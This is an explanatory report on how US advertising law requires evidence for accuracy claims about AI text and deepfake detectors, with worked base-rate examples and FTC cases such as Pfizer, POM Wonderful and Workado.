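# Requiring evidence for marketing claims about AI safety and detection tools

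## What detection tools claim and how their errors are counted

AI detection and safety tools sort text, images, people or the output of other software into classes such as machine-written or human-written, genuine or fake, and harmful or harmless. Companies sell them to schools, publishers, employers, music distributors and stadiums, and often advertise them with a single number. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for its claim that its text detector was over 98 percent accurate. A buyer who reads "98 percent accurate" has to work out what the seller is claiming, and if the claim is false, the person harmed is often someone other than the buyer.

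Two terms recur in disputes over such claims. *Substantiation* is the evidence an advertiser holds for an objective claim before making it. The Workado settlement, quoted by CyberScoop, requires this evidence "at the time such representation is first made". *AI-washing* is making false or exaggerated statements about a product's or company's use of AI, or about what its AI can do, so an inflated accuracy figure can be AI-washing even when the product does use AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists both inflated performance claims and products falsely labeled as AI-driven among the FTC's enforcement concerns.

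### The tools

Text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the detector Pangram as a trained neural network, while GPTZero relies on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a language model finds the text. Deepfake detectors do the equivalent job for images, video and audio. Boisvert (2026) points out in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that music detectors estimate a probability from incidental features of the recording and do not examine how the song was made.

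Hallucination detectors check a generative model's output for hallucinations, which are statements the model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by the source material. Bias-testing tools compare how a system treats different groups, for instance the shares of men and women whom a hiring program recommends. Weapon detectors scan people at an entrance, or camera footage, for guns and knives. Safety filters block harmful requests to a chatbot or harmful answers from it.

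The same method of counting errors works for nearly all of these tools. Bias testing, however, measures a gap between groups, so the method applies only after someone has decided how large a gap counts as bias.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector typically computes a score for each item and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, find this structure in all the recent text detectors they review. Every item then ends in one of four ways. A flagged item that belongs to the target class (an AI-written essay, say) is a true positive, TP. A flagged item that does not belong is a false positive, FP, or false alarm. An unflagged item is a false negative, FN, or miss, if it belongs to the target class, and a true negative, TN, if it does not. Four measures follow from the counts:

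$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Most of the confusion in advertising comes from the denominators. The detection rate is the share of AI-written essays that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged essays that are AI-written, and the flagged essays are the ones a teacher has to review.

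Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Janga and Zhan show how large this tradeoff can be, using simulated scores for passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a threshold chosen for passages four times as long, the simulated detector caught about 56 percent of machine text and wrongly flagged about 12 percent of human text. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to about 1 percent but also reduced detection to 15 percent. Only the threshold differed between the two cases. A seller could truthfully advertise the 56 percent detection rate or the 1 percent false alarm rate, but a buyer would be wrong to assume that the detector achieves both at once.

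Setting a detector's threshold requires judging which error is worse. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-writing detection to schools, told NPR for *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. Researchers often share this priority. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a text detector, reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, on the ground that falsely accusing a human writer is unacceptable in academic or forensic settings. For a weapon detector at a school door, a miss is arguably the worse error, since people may die, while a false alarm usually leads only to a bag search.

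A developer sets a detector's false-positive rate by scoring a large body of human-written text and choosing the threshold that gives the desired rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scored 30,925 human-written abstracts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 1 percent of them scored at or above it. It then measured how many AI rewrites the detector caught.

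The resulting 1 percent false-positive rate applies to the texts used to set the threshold. *IdeaLens* (2026), which was calibrated on 80,000 human documents, warns that such a threshold may not keep its false-positive rate on other kinds of writing. Janga and Zhan set a threshold for the detector Binoculars to give 5 percent false positives on 200-token passages, and the same threshold wrongly flagged 29 percent of 10-token passages. They also found that a single threshold for a different detector, applied to 50-token passages, wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of Wikipedia text and 0.8 percent of news text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports false-positive rates on real web pages above the 1 percent set on benchmark text, but it overstates them somewhat because its method counts every flagged page in the control sample as an error.

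### How rarity changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. A university runs 1,000 essays through it, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 98 of those 100, along with 18 of the 900 human essays. AI wrote 98 of the 116 flagged essays, so precision is about 84 percent, and roughly one accused student in six is innocent.

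Now a video platform runs the same detector, with the same two rates, on 100,000 clips that include 100 fakes. It again flags 98 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 99,900 genuine clips, which is 1,998. The platform's staff therefore receive 2,096 flags, and fewer than 5 percent of them are correct.

The difference lies in the base rate, the share of all screened items that belong to the target class. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate:

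$$\text{accuracy} = bD + (1-b)(1-F) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD+(1-b)F}$$

With $D$ at 98 percent and $F$ at 2 percent, the base rate drops out of the first formula, so accuracy is 98 percent for both the university and the platform. The second formula still depends on the base rate, so even a true accuracy figure from the seller can leave the buyer unable to tell whether a flag is nearly conclusive or nearly worthless. The counts below are for 100,000 screened items.

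| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of a tool that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 1,800 | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 1,960 | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | under 5% | 98% | 99.9% |

The last column shows that accuracy alone can mean little. When 2 percent of items are fake, a tool that never flags anything is right 98 percent of the time, and its seller could advertise that figure. When fakes are even rarer, this useless tool is more accurate than the detector in the table.

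When targets are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Detecting every target would have given the video platform two more correct flags. For even half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Buyers seldom know the base rate, which depends on what one counts. The streaming service Deezer disclosed in July 2026 that wholly AI-generated songs had peaked at more than half of new uploads in June but accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of plays, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With those shares in the table, a flag from the example detector would be right about 98 times in 100 on a random upload and about half the time on a random play. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes,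 in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed visual content online is fake. That estimate would be a poor guide for, say, an insurer checking customers' photographs.

Counting flags does not give the base rate either, because some flags are errors. In its first weeks of AI detection in 2023, Turnitin (2023) processed 38.5 million submissions and reported more than 20 percent AI writing in 9.6 percent of them, or about 3.7 million. The company said its false-positive rate for such documents was below 1 percent, based on a test of 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT. If students had written 35 million of the submissions themselves, a rate of 1 percent, the upper limit of Turnitin's claim, would mean 350,000 wrongly flagged papers, or nearly one flag in ten.

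### What sellers have meant by the number

Advertised figures in the high nineties have referred to several different quantities. When Turnitin announced its detector, Times Higher Education ran the headline *Turnitin announces AI detector with ‘97 per cent accuracy’*. Turnitin's own statement gave 97 percent as the detection rate, the share of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing that the detector identified, and put the false-positive rate under 1 in 100. On a test set split evenly between human and AI text, those two rates would give an accuracy of at least 98 percent, so the headline would have understated the detector's claimed accuracy.

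On its website, GPTZero describes accuracy in the usual way, as a combination of correct answers on AI text and on human text. But it explains its own 99 percent accuracy as classifying AI writing correctly 99 times out of 100. That is a detection rate, which measures only performance on AI text, so a program that flagged every document would score 100 percent.

A percentage can also be a threshold for flagging a paper. In EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, Turnitin says it flags writing only when it is "98 percent sure" that AI wrote it, to keep false positives under 1 percent. The 98 percent would also describe how often a flag is right, but only if the scores were true probabilities for the mix of papers a particular school collects. That mix differs between a school where almost nobody uses AI and one where half the class does.

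The phrase "false-positive rate" has likewise been used for two different measures. Turnitin's figure of under 1 percent for documents is a share of human-written documents, which is the correct definition. Its figure of about 4 percent for sentences is the share of *highlighted* sentences that a human wrote, or 1 minus precision. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, a post by Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, uses the same name for this second measure. The two figures cannot sensibly be compared. In the university example, the 18 false flags are 2 percent of the human essays and about 16 percent of the flagged ones. A seller who reported the 2 percent as the share of flagged essays written by humans would understate that share by a factor of eight.

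Some sellers report results for human and AI text separately. An older Copyleaks product page advertised "over 99% accuracy" and a false-positive rate of 0.03 percent, alongside separate results for six languages. In English, the detector correctly classified 99.97 percent of human texts and 99.20 percent of AI texts. In Portuguese, it correctly classified 99.95 percent of human texts but only 93.08 percent of AI texts, so its accuracy on an evenly split test would have been about 96.5 percent. Readers can calculate this only because the company published the breakdown. For a newer version, Copyleaks (2026) also gives the test date, the model number and the measures it used. None of this information includes the buyer's base rate, which no seller can know in advance.

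### The buyer and the person judged

Companies that sell detectors aim their advertising at buyers. The school district of Broward County, Florida, is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, NPR found, and a district near Cleveland pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year to license its software for 27 teachers. Buyers of this size can ask for test data, run a trial or decline to renew. The student whose essay goes through the software has no contract with the seller and probably never saw the advertisement.

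Misses and false alarms affect these parties differently. A miss mostly lets down the buyer or the people the buyer meant to protect, such as pupils at a school with a weapon detector. Readers can be let down too. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the Authors Guild argues that they may lose trust in publishing when AI work goes undetected. A false alarm harms the person judged, such as an author who loses a contract and a reputation, in the Guild's example.

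Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, told NPR that teachers had accused her of using AI on three assignments in one school year. The evidence for one was a screenshot showing a 30.76 percent probability of AI use, which, read literally, means the software rated her work more likely human than not. The teacher lowered her grade anyway but, according to her mother, withdrew the suspicion after a meeting weeks later. Repeated screening makes such accusations more likely than a single error rate suggests. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a student who submits 30 honest pieces of work has about a 45 percent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. However, the errors may not be independent. Boisvert reports that electronic music draws the most false positives, and an artist who always works in a style that triggers the detector will be accused repeatedly.

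Job applicants are in a similar position. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the result. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, and an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

Musicians face detection tools when they distribute their music, and King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict. The distributor TuneCore, which had worked with the metalcore band Zao for more than ten years, questioned the band over suspected AI use shortly before a release in April 2026. The band responded by publishing its recording files and at first could not reach a person at the company, 凤凰网 reports. The dancehall veteran Papa Michigan answered a TuneCore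 flag by posting video of the studio and the players, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026). Both could show evidence of how they made their music, but a student who typed an essay in one sitting may have much less.

Sellers attach cautions to their tools. Turnitin's website tells schools not to use a score as the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told NPR that the product is not "a punishment tool". These cautions help the person being judged only if the person running the software follows them. Ostovitz's district had not bought a detector and advised staff against relying on one, but her teacher had used one independently.

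## How US law requires a reasonable basis before a claim is made

US advertising law requires sellers to have adequate evidence for an objective claim before they make it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 1972 the FTC has counted making objective claims without such evidence among them. Lawyers call this evidence a *reasonable basis*.

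Suppose a company sells banks a tool that checks video calls with customers opening accounts, and advertises that it "detects 98 percent of deepfakes". Whether the company has complied with the reasonable-basis requirement depends on what its audience takes the ad to mean, whether that meaning is a factual claim or just sales talk, and whether the ad refers to a particular kind of proof. If the ad mentions no proof, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence the company needed. The company must have had that evidence, and relied on it, before the ad ran.

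### The sunburn case

The reasonable-basis rule began with a case about Un-Burn, a nonprescription sunburn product made by Pfizer. Pfizer's television ads said that Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and stops pain fast. FTC staff brought two charges in 1970, and the agency's commissioners decided them in 1972. *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2011) reprints their opinion.

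In one charge, the staff argued that the ads were deceptive because they implied that Pfizer had run well-controlled scientific tests. Pfizer replied that nobody would infer scientific testing from such a frivolous ad, and the Commission agreed that the ads did not reasonably imply such tests.

The Commission made new law on the other charge, unfairness. It held that a company treats consumers unfairly if it makes a product claim without a reasonable basis, even if the product turns out to work. Its reasoning was economic. Investigating a cheap product costs a buyer more than the purchase is worth, and investigating a complex one may cost more than any household can afford. The manufacturer has the equipment and expertise, so testing the product once costs society far less than having every customer test it. An unsupported claim can also take sales from competitors.

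The Commission still dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, ruling that the staff had not proved its narrow position that only well-controlled tests could support the claims. Pfizer had pointed to the medical literature and to dermatologists who had used the same active ingredients for 50 to 70 years.

The Commission gave no weight to Pfizer's conclusion that it could make the same claims as competing products with much the same ingredients. A detector company therefore could not justify a 98 percent claim by pointing to rivals who advertise the same figure. A valid test of a similar product might have helped Pfizer if it had known of the test and relied on it. By analogy, a company that builds its product on another developer's detection model might be able to use that developer's test results if the two products are similar enough.

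### False claims and unsupported claims

If a company advertises that its tool catches 98 percent of deepfakes, the FTC can challenge the claim on two grounds. It can allege that the claim is false, in which case it must show that the tool catches a smaller share than advertised. Or it can allege that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim, in which case it must show that the company's evidence was inadequate when the ad ran. If the evidence was inadequate, the company would lose on the second theory even if the tool did catch 98 percent of deepfakes.

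The *Pfizer* opinion treated making a claim without a reasonable basis as unfair. The FTC later held that it was also deceptive, because people who hear a factual claim assume the seller has some basis for it. On this view, an unsupported claim misleads buyers about the seller's evidence even if the claim is true. The FTC (1984) adopted both theories in the policy statement that still governs the subject, adding that consumers would rely less on a claim if they knew the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it.

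The difference matters most for the date of the evidence. Either side can use evidence from any time when the FTC alleges that a claim is false, but if the FTC alleges that the claim lacked a reasonable basis, the company cannot defend itself with a test it ran after publishing the ad. The FTC may consider such later evidence only when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether an apparent flaw in the earlier evidence had any practical importance, and how broad an order should be. If a bank's own trial later confirmed the 98 percent figure, the FTC might well drop the matter, but the company would still have broken the law.

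The second theory is also easier for the FTC to investigate. Proving the figure false might require access to the software, a large set of genuine and fake videos, and an expert to run the test. To find out whether the company had support for the figure, the FTC can start by asking for the company's file. According to the 1984 statement, it does this by informal letter or, if necessary, by a formal civil investigative demand.

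### What the audience takes the ad to mean

In *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) described the FTC's inquiry in three steps. The agency identifies the claims an ad conveys, decides whether they are false, misleading or unsupported, and asks whether they would matter to a buyer. A detection rate clearly matters to a bank, so the seller and the FTC would probably argue over the first two steps.

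The FTC identifies an ad's claims by the overall impression the ad leaves. It holds the advertiser to any meaning that at least "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would be likely to take from the ad, even if the advertiser intended something else. The FTC expects companies to know the reasonable interpretations of their ads and to have support for each one before the ads run.

An advertised figure of 98 percent is hard to support under this rule because it has several reasonable readings. The company may mean that its tool caught 98 percent of the fakes in its own test set. A bank manager may think the figure covers the fakes criminals are sending this month, over poor connections and made with software that did not exist when the company ran its test. Another manager may conclude that a flag is right 98 times out of 100, although the true rate depends on what share of callers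 are fake. If enough reasonable buyers read the ad this last way, the company needs support for a claim that no single test could establish for every bank. It is safest for the company to state which measure it means and what it tested. The phrase "zero bias" is similarly ambiguous.

Pictures can also convey a claim. Television ads for the back-pain pill Doan's showed a large package in front of smaller packages of Bayer, Advil and Tylenol, and mentioned an ingredient the others lacked. The FTC alleged that these ads represented Doan's as more effective for back pain, in a complaint reprinted by Shaheen and colleagues. An administrative law judge found that no study had shown this. A company selling deepfake detectors could make the same kind of implied claim with a chart of features its rivals lack.

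A weak disclaimer does not change the overall impression an ad gives. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, described some of its medical studies as "preliminary" or "promising". The FTC found that these words did little to qualify results that the ads otherwise presented as wholly positive. In a 2016 Federal Register policy statement on homeopathic drugs, the FTC warned that perfunctory disclaimers are unlikely to work and that a disclosure may have to be part of the claim itself. A footnote reading "results may vary" would therefore do little for the bank tool. It would be much more effective to state the test conditions in the claim: "Detected 98 percent of the fakes in our March test of studio-quality video."

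Some limits favor the advertiser. In an earlier case, the Commission observed that calling a pastry Danish is lawful even if a few people believe it comes from Denmark. The Commission also judges an ad from the standpoint of its intended audience. A national bank's fraud analysts may know that a detection rate does not measure false alarms, while the manager of a small credit union may not, so the same words could require different support in a technical journal and in a mass mailing.

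### Sales talk and factual claims

Advertisers need no evidence for *puffery*, meaning exaggeration so vague or far-fetched that nobody would expect proof of it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, illustrates the boundary with an inflatable swimming aid whose maker claimed it was "invisible" under a bathing suit and made the wearer "unsinkable". In 1963 the Commission dismissed "invisible" as harmless hyperbole but held that "unsinkable", which could lead a swimmer who relied on it to drown, was deceptive.

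"Peace of mind for your bank" is clearly puffery and "detects 98 percent of deepfakes" is a factual claim, but "the most accurate detector on the market" is harder to classify. Senator Burton Wheeler, a sponsor of the 1938 law that extended the FTC's powers to protect consumers, told the Senate that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly called his rayon the best in the world. But by 1973 the FTC had issued guidelines warning advertisers against exaggerated statements that consumers could misconstrue and comparisons that don't say what the product is better than. Wheeler himself distinguished opinions from facts that someone could show to be true or false. A side-by-side test could show which of several detectors makes the fewest errors, so "most accurate" would probably need support. "Most trusted" is closer to opinion, although a survey could test it.

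### Claims that proof exists

"Detects 98 percent of deepfakes" is an *efficacy claim*, which describes what a product does. "Independent tests show that it detects 98 percent of deepfakes" is an *establishment claim*, because it also states that a particular kind of proof exists. The seller must then have exactly that proof. A test by the company's own engineers would not support the word "independent", even if it were better than any outside test.

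When the wording is more general, such as "scientifically proven", the seller needs evidence that would satisfy experts in the relevant field. Images can have the same effect, and Shaheen and colleagues give the example of people in lab coats. An ad that mentions a study does not always make an establishment claim, because it may describe the research in enough detail for readers to judge it themselves. This gives detector companies a reason to publish their test conditions.

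POM's advertising shows how an establishment claim can fail despite extensive research. By 2010 the company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. In one, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year. A measure of their arterial plaque fell by as much as 30 percent, while it rose in nine patients who drank none. Two larger studies, in which 73 and 289 people were randomly assigned to juice or a placebo, found no significant difference. POM still ran a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009 that featured the 30 percent figure and left out the larger studies.

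POM was equally selective about which measures it reported. In a study of erectile dysfunction, its juice had no detectable effect on a validated 15-question test. POM instead advertised the result of a single unvalidated question, on which the effect was close to statistically significant. A detector company does much the same if it tests its tool on five sets of videos and advertises only the best score.

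The Commission found that 36 of POM's ads and promotional items claimed that its products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of disease, and that 34 of them also said this was clinically proven. Relying on medical experts, it concluded that both kinds of claim required at least one randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to receive the product or not. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld these findings in 2015.

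*Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* (Preston, 1987) begins its history of cases about claimed proof with Rapid Shave, a shaving cream whose television commercials appeared to show it letting a razor shave sandpaper. The commercials actually showed loose sand on plexiglas. The maker argued that the trick harmed nobody if the cream worked as advertised, but the FTC held that faking the proof was deceptive in itself, and the Supreme Court upheld its order in 1965. A video that appears to show a detector catching fakes live, but replays results its developers prepared earlier, would be open to the same objection.

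An advertiser that drops the word "proven" may still need nearly as much evidence. The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (1983) required two well-controlled clinical tests before Sterling could advertise proof that Bayer Aspirin was superior, but only a reasonable basis for claims that its pain relievers were superior. The distinction mattered less a year later in a case about Aspercreme, a pain-relieving cream that contained no aspirin. According to *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C*, the Commission found that the maker had falsely represented that the cream contained aspirin and had claimed without adequate support that it worked better than aspirin. The Commission applied the six factors to the ordinary efficacy claims and required two clinical tests for those too.

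Thompson Medical objected that the FTC had previously required two tests only for claims of proof, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported when the company petitioned the Supreme Court. The D.C. Circuit had affirmed the FTC's order in *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C* (1986), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Depending on the six factors, a detector company can therefore need as much evidence for a plain claim as for a claim of proof.

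### The six factors and the bank's detector

The factors in the 1984 statement are the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a truthful one, the cost of developing evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. Neither the FTC nor the courts have assigned them weights.

The type of claim made for the bank tool suggests that the company needs an actual test to support it. In *Pfizer* the Commission considered how specific a claim was as well as its subject, and a percentage is very specific. General knowledge of machine learning might support a claim that the tool can recognize some deepfakes, but it could not show that the tool catches 98 percent of them rather than 90 percent.

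The type of product is harder to assess. A bank cannot judge the detector through ordinary use, because nobody tells the bank which fakes got through. But the Commission in *Pfizer* assumed a consumer who could not investigate, whereas a large bank can run a trial on its own recordings before signing a contract. The company would argue that such a buyer needs less protection. A small credit union has fewer resources, and the customers whose faces the tool examines cannot test it.

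Those customers also make the consequences of a false claim harder to assess. A missed fake may let a criminal open an account in someone else's name, while a false alarm makes a genuine applicant prove that they are real. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* contrasts safety claims for dangerous products, which need strong support, with performance claims that put only a little money at risk. Bank fraud falls between these cases because the loss is financial but can be large. The FTC did not say in 1984 whether it would count harm to people other than the purchaser. Even if it does, the company could reply that its ad promised nothing about false alarms, and the FTC would have to show that buyers understood the 98 percent figure to include them.

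Truthful claims would help banks compare products, which is a reason not to demand the most expensive evidence. Shaheen and colleagues argue that a strict standard does little harm when a claim is almost never true, such as a promise of weight loss while watching television. When some products do work, the same standard can keep useful information from buyers and discourage innovation. Some detectors do catch deepfakes, so an honest company should be able to afford the proof it needs to advertise that.

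A basic test would cost the company much less than a trial costs a drug maker, because software can score thousands of labeled videos without recruiting patients. Realistic videos cost more, since the company would need genuine customers on bad connections and fakes made with current tools. Banks may also refuse to share recordings for privacy reasons, so it is uncertain whether the FTC would require a trial inside a working bank. But a high cost would not entitle the company to keep an unsupported claim. When POM complained about the price of clinical trials, the court answered that POM could choose a more modest claim and disclose the limits of its research.

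Expert opinion may be the least predictable of the six factors. In the POM case, cardiologists and urologists told the Commission that claims about preventing or treating disease required randomized trials. Specialists in deepfake detection might disagree over whether a public set of test videos is enough, how recent the fakes must be, or whether the test should account for criminals who adapt to the detector.

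The FTC's case against the supplement seller Lane Labs, which Shaheen and colleagues recount, shows how disagreement between experts can affect the outcome. The FTC accused the company of violating an earlier order by promoting a calcium supplement and a male fertility product without competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC's experts objected that some of the company's studies had too few participants or used rats, and that one measured bone density while the ads promised fewer fractures. The company's experts answered each objection. In 2009 a federal judge refused to hold Lane Labs in contempt, reasoning that credible experts merely disagreed and that the company had sought expert advice before relying on the research. An appeals court sent the case back in 2010 for a closer review of each claim, so the 2009 ruling is weak authority. Still, a detector company with one respectable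 expert could make a similar argument.

Together, the factors probably require a test of the product as sold, on videos its developers did not use to build it, including fakes of the kinds banks now face. They do not settle who must run the test or whether it must take place under working conditions. The 1973 note criticized this uncertainty soon after *Pfizer*, observing that an advertiser and the FTC could apply the same factors and reach opposite results.

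### Having the evidence before the ad runs

A company must have its evidence and rely on it. In *Pfizer*, the Commission noted a test of a competing product but found too little evidence that Pfizer had known of the test and used it when deciding to market Un-Burn. A detector company would probably fail for the same reason if its engineers had a good test result but nobody consulted it before the marketing department chose the number to advertise.

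The evidence must also fit the claim. After the FTC filed its complaint, Pfizer paid for a well-controlled trial of Un-Burn. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that the trial compared the product with a neutral substance. It could show that Un-Burn worked better than nothing, but not that it anesthetized nerves, as the ads had promised. Similarly, if a detector beats random guessing or its previous version in a test, that does not show that it catches 98 percent of fakes.

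The Commission judges a company by what it knew and what a reasonably careful advertiser would have discovered. A company that tested its tool in January and learned in June that a popular new video generator defeats it could not safely keep advertising the January figure. POM similarly kept promoting its ten-patient result after two larger studies failed to find the effect.

A company can be ordered to stop making a claim even if it acted in good faith. Matthew Tupper, POM's former president, argued that the FTC had not proved he knew the ads were misleading. Judge Srinivasan replied that the FTC has to prove an individual's knowledge only when it seeks money, and here it had sought only an order governing future conduct. Under the 1984 statement, the duty to have a reasonable basis also applies to advertising agencies, so an agency that repeats a client's 98 percent claim should ask where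 the number came from.

### How much proof an order can demand

After finding POM liable, the FTC ordered it to have at least two randomized controlled trials before claiming that any of its products treats or prevents any disease. POM argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects truthful commercial speech but not misleading ads. The Amendment therefore gave POM no defense for its past claims. But the order also restricted future ads, some of which might be true, so the FTC had to show a "reasonable fit" between the restriction and the goal of preventing deception.

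The court accepted a requirement of one randomized trial but rejected a requirement of two. The FTC had shown that POM's past claims were misleading because no randomized trial supported them, so it could require one for similar claims in future. The court reasoned that under a two-trial requirement, even if a single large trial were so well conducted that every expert considered the matter settled, POM could not tell consumers about the result without a disclaimer calling the evidence inconclusive. That disclaimer would itself be misleading. The FTC's own experts had testified that two trials were necessary for the heart disease claims but that one could be enough for the other two conditions.

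The ruling did not forbid all two-trial orders. The court noted that the FTC had good reasons to require two trials for claims that one pain reliever works better than another, because pain is subjective and scientists in that field expect researchers to repeat a result. The FTC would need similar reasons to require two independent tests from a detector company. It might point out that results vary greatly from one set of videos to another, so a single test is weak evidence of how the detector will perform for the next bank. Its case would be weaker if it required the same number of tests for every claim the company might ever make.

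### From juice to software

Most of the leading cases concern health products, but the duty to have a reasonable basis covers objective claims about any product or service. One of the decisions the FTC relied on in *Pfizer* was about prices. The New York Jewelry Company had advertised eyeglasses for $7.50 but sold fewer than 10 of 1,400 pairs at that price. The FTC ordered it not to advertise discount prices again without first conducting a statistically significant survey of prices in its area, and a federal appeals court enforced the order in 1970. Under that order, the company could owe penalties for advertising without the survey even if its prices were low. An accuracy figure is also a statistical claim, and a seller can support it by measuring a suitable sample.

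Medical standards of proof transfer less directly. For health, safety and efficacy claims, the FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or other research that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively by methods their profession accepts. This definition, which the Federal Register statement repeats, leaves the choice of method to the field, and in medicine that often leads to randomized trials. In *FTC v. Direct Marketing Concepts*, for example, a federal court in Massachusetts wrote in 2008 that it seemed well accepted that health-related efficacy claims need double-blind, placebo-controlled studies. The First Circuit affirmed the decision in 2010.

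Detector companies can serve the purpose of clinical trials without copying every feature. The Commission explained in the POM case that a control group separates a product's effect from the placebo effect and the passage of time. A video file has no placebo effect, but a test still needs genuine videos alongside the fakes to reveal false alarms. Blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing who received the treatment, guards against bias. The nearest equivalent for software is to keep the test videos away from the people who build and adjust the detector.

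Random assignment becomes important when the ad makes a claim about cause and effect. To support "detects 98 percent of deepfakes", the company can test the tool on videos already known to be real or fake. If the claim is "cuts account fraud by half", fraud may have fallen because criminals moved to another bank, or because the bank introduced a second identity check in the same month. The company would therefore need to compare similar applications that did and did not go through the tool, preferably assigned at random.

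The assumption that the product stays the same is the hardest part of these rules to apply to AI detection tools. In 2010, FTC settlements with the supplement seller Iovate and with Nestlé required, for certain claims, two human studies of the advertised product or an "essentially equivalent" one. Shaheen and colleagues report that an equivalent product had to have the same active ingredients in the same form and dose, and that a company could add other ingredients only with reliable evidence that they were unlikely to make the product less effective. A detector may change with every software update, and the deepfakes it has to catch change too. A strict analogy would require a full new test after each update. A looser one would let the company keep its performance figure if a smaller test showed that the update had not made the tool worse, but that test would not be enough if the fakes had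 improved in the meantime.

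## AI text detectors: the Workado case and the record of false accusations

A text detector works best on writing similar to its training examples and can fail badly on other writing. Workado advertised an accuracy figure measured on research abstracts to people who wanted to check marketing copy. Tests since 2025 have found very low false-positive rates for the best commercial detectors, so it is no longer accurate to say that such tools don't work. But those tests cover some kinds of writing far better than others, and a detector that rarely flags human writing may still miss much machine text.

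### How text detectors work

Many detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network passages labeled as human or machine writing and adjust it until its scores separate the two groups. Pangram's developers also use hard negative mining, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). They look for human passages that the current version wrongly flags and train the next version on them.

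Other detectors rely on perplexity. If a language model gives each word in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the passage has a perplexity of 20. Language models usually pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The detector Binoculars refines this approach by scoring each passage with two language models. The weakness of the approach is that people also write predictably, especially when they use stock phrases and simple sentences.

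Trained classifiers have a different weakness in that they can miss text from language models they were not trained on. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts and trained detectors on the results, setting each threshold to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. Detectors caught a median of 99.9 percent of rewrites by the version they were built for. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6 percent of those by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, and detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI versions missed nearly everything from GPT-4. The more two versions differed in their word frequencies, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs). This suggests that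 the detectors relied heavily on words characteristic of particular models.

Unfamiliar text can cause false accusations too. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* reports that when the topic or the generating model changes, a strong classifier can label human writing as machine-made with high confidence. A high score therefore doesn't show that the detector was trained on similar writing.

### The Workado case

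Workado, an Arizona company then called Content at Scale AI, sold software for producing marketing text. It also offered an AI Content Detector, free for limited use and, from September 2023 to August 2024, by subscription at $49 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* reproduces the company's web pages, which advertised "98.3% accuracy" in telling human writing from the output of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other programs. Workado said the detector's training data included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. It also said the tool was so good that it would flag human writing as AI if it sounded robotic, although such a result would be a false positive.

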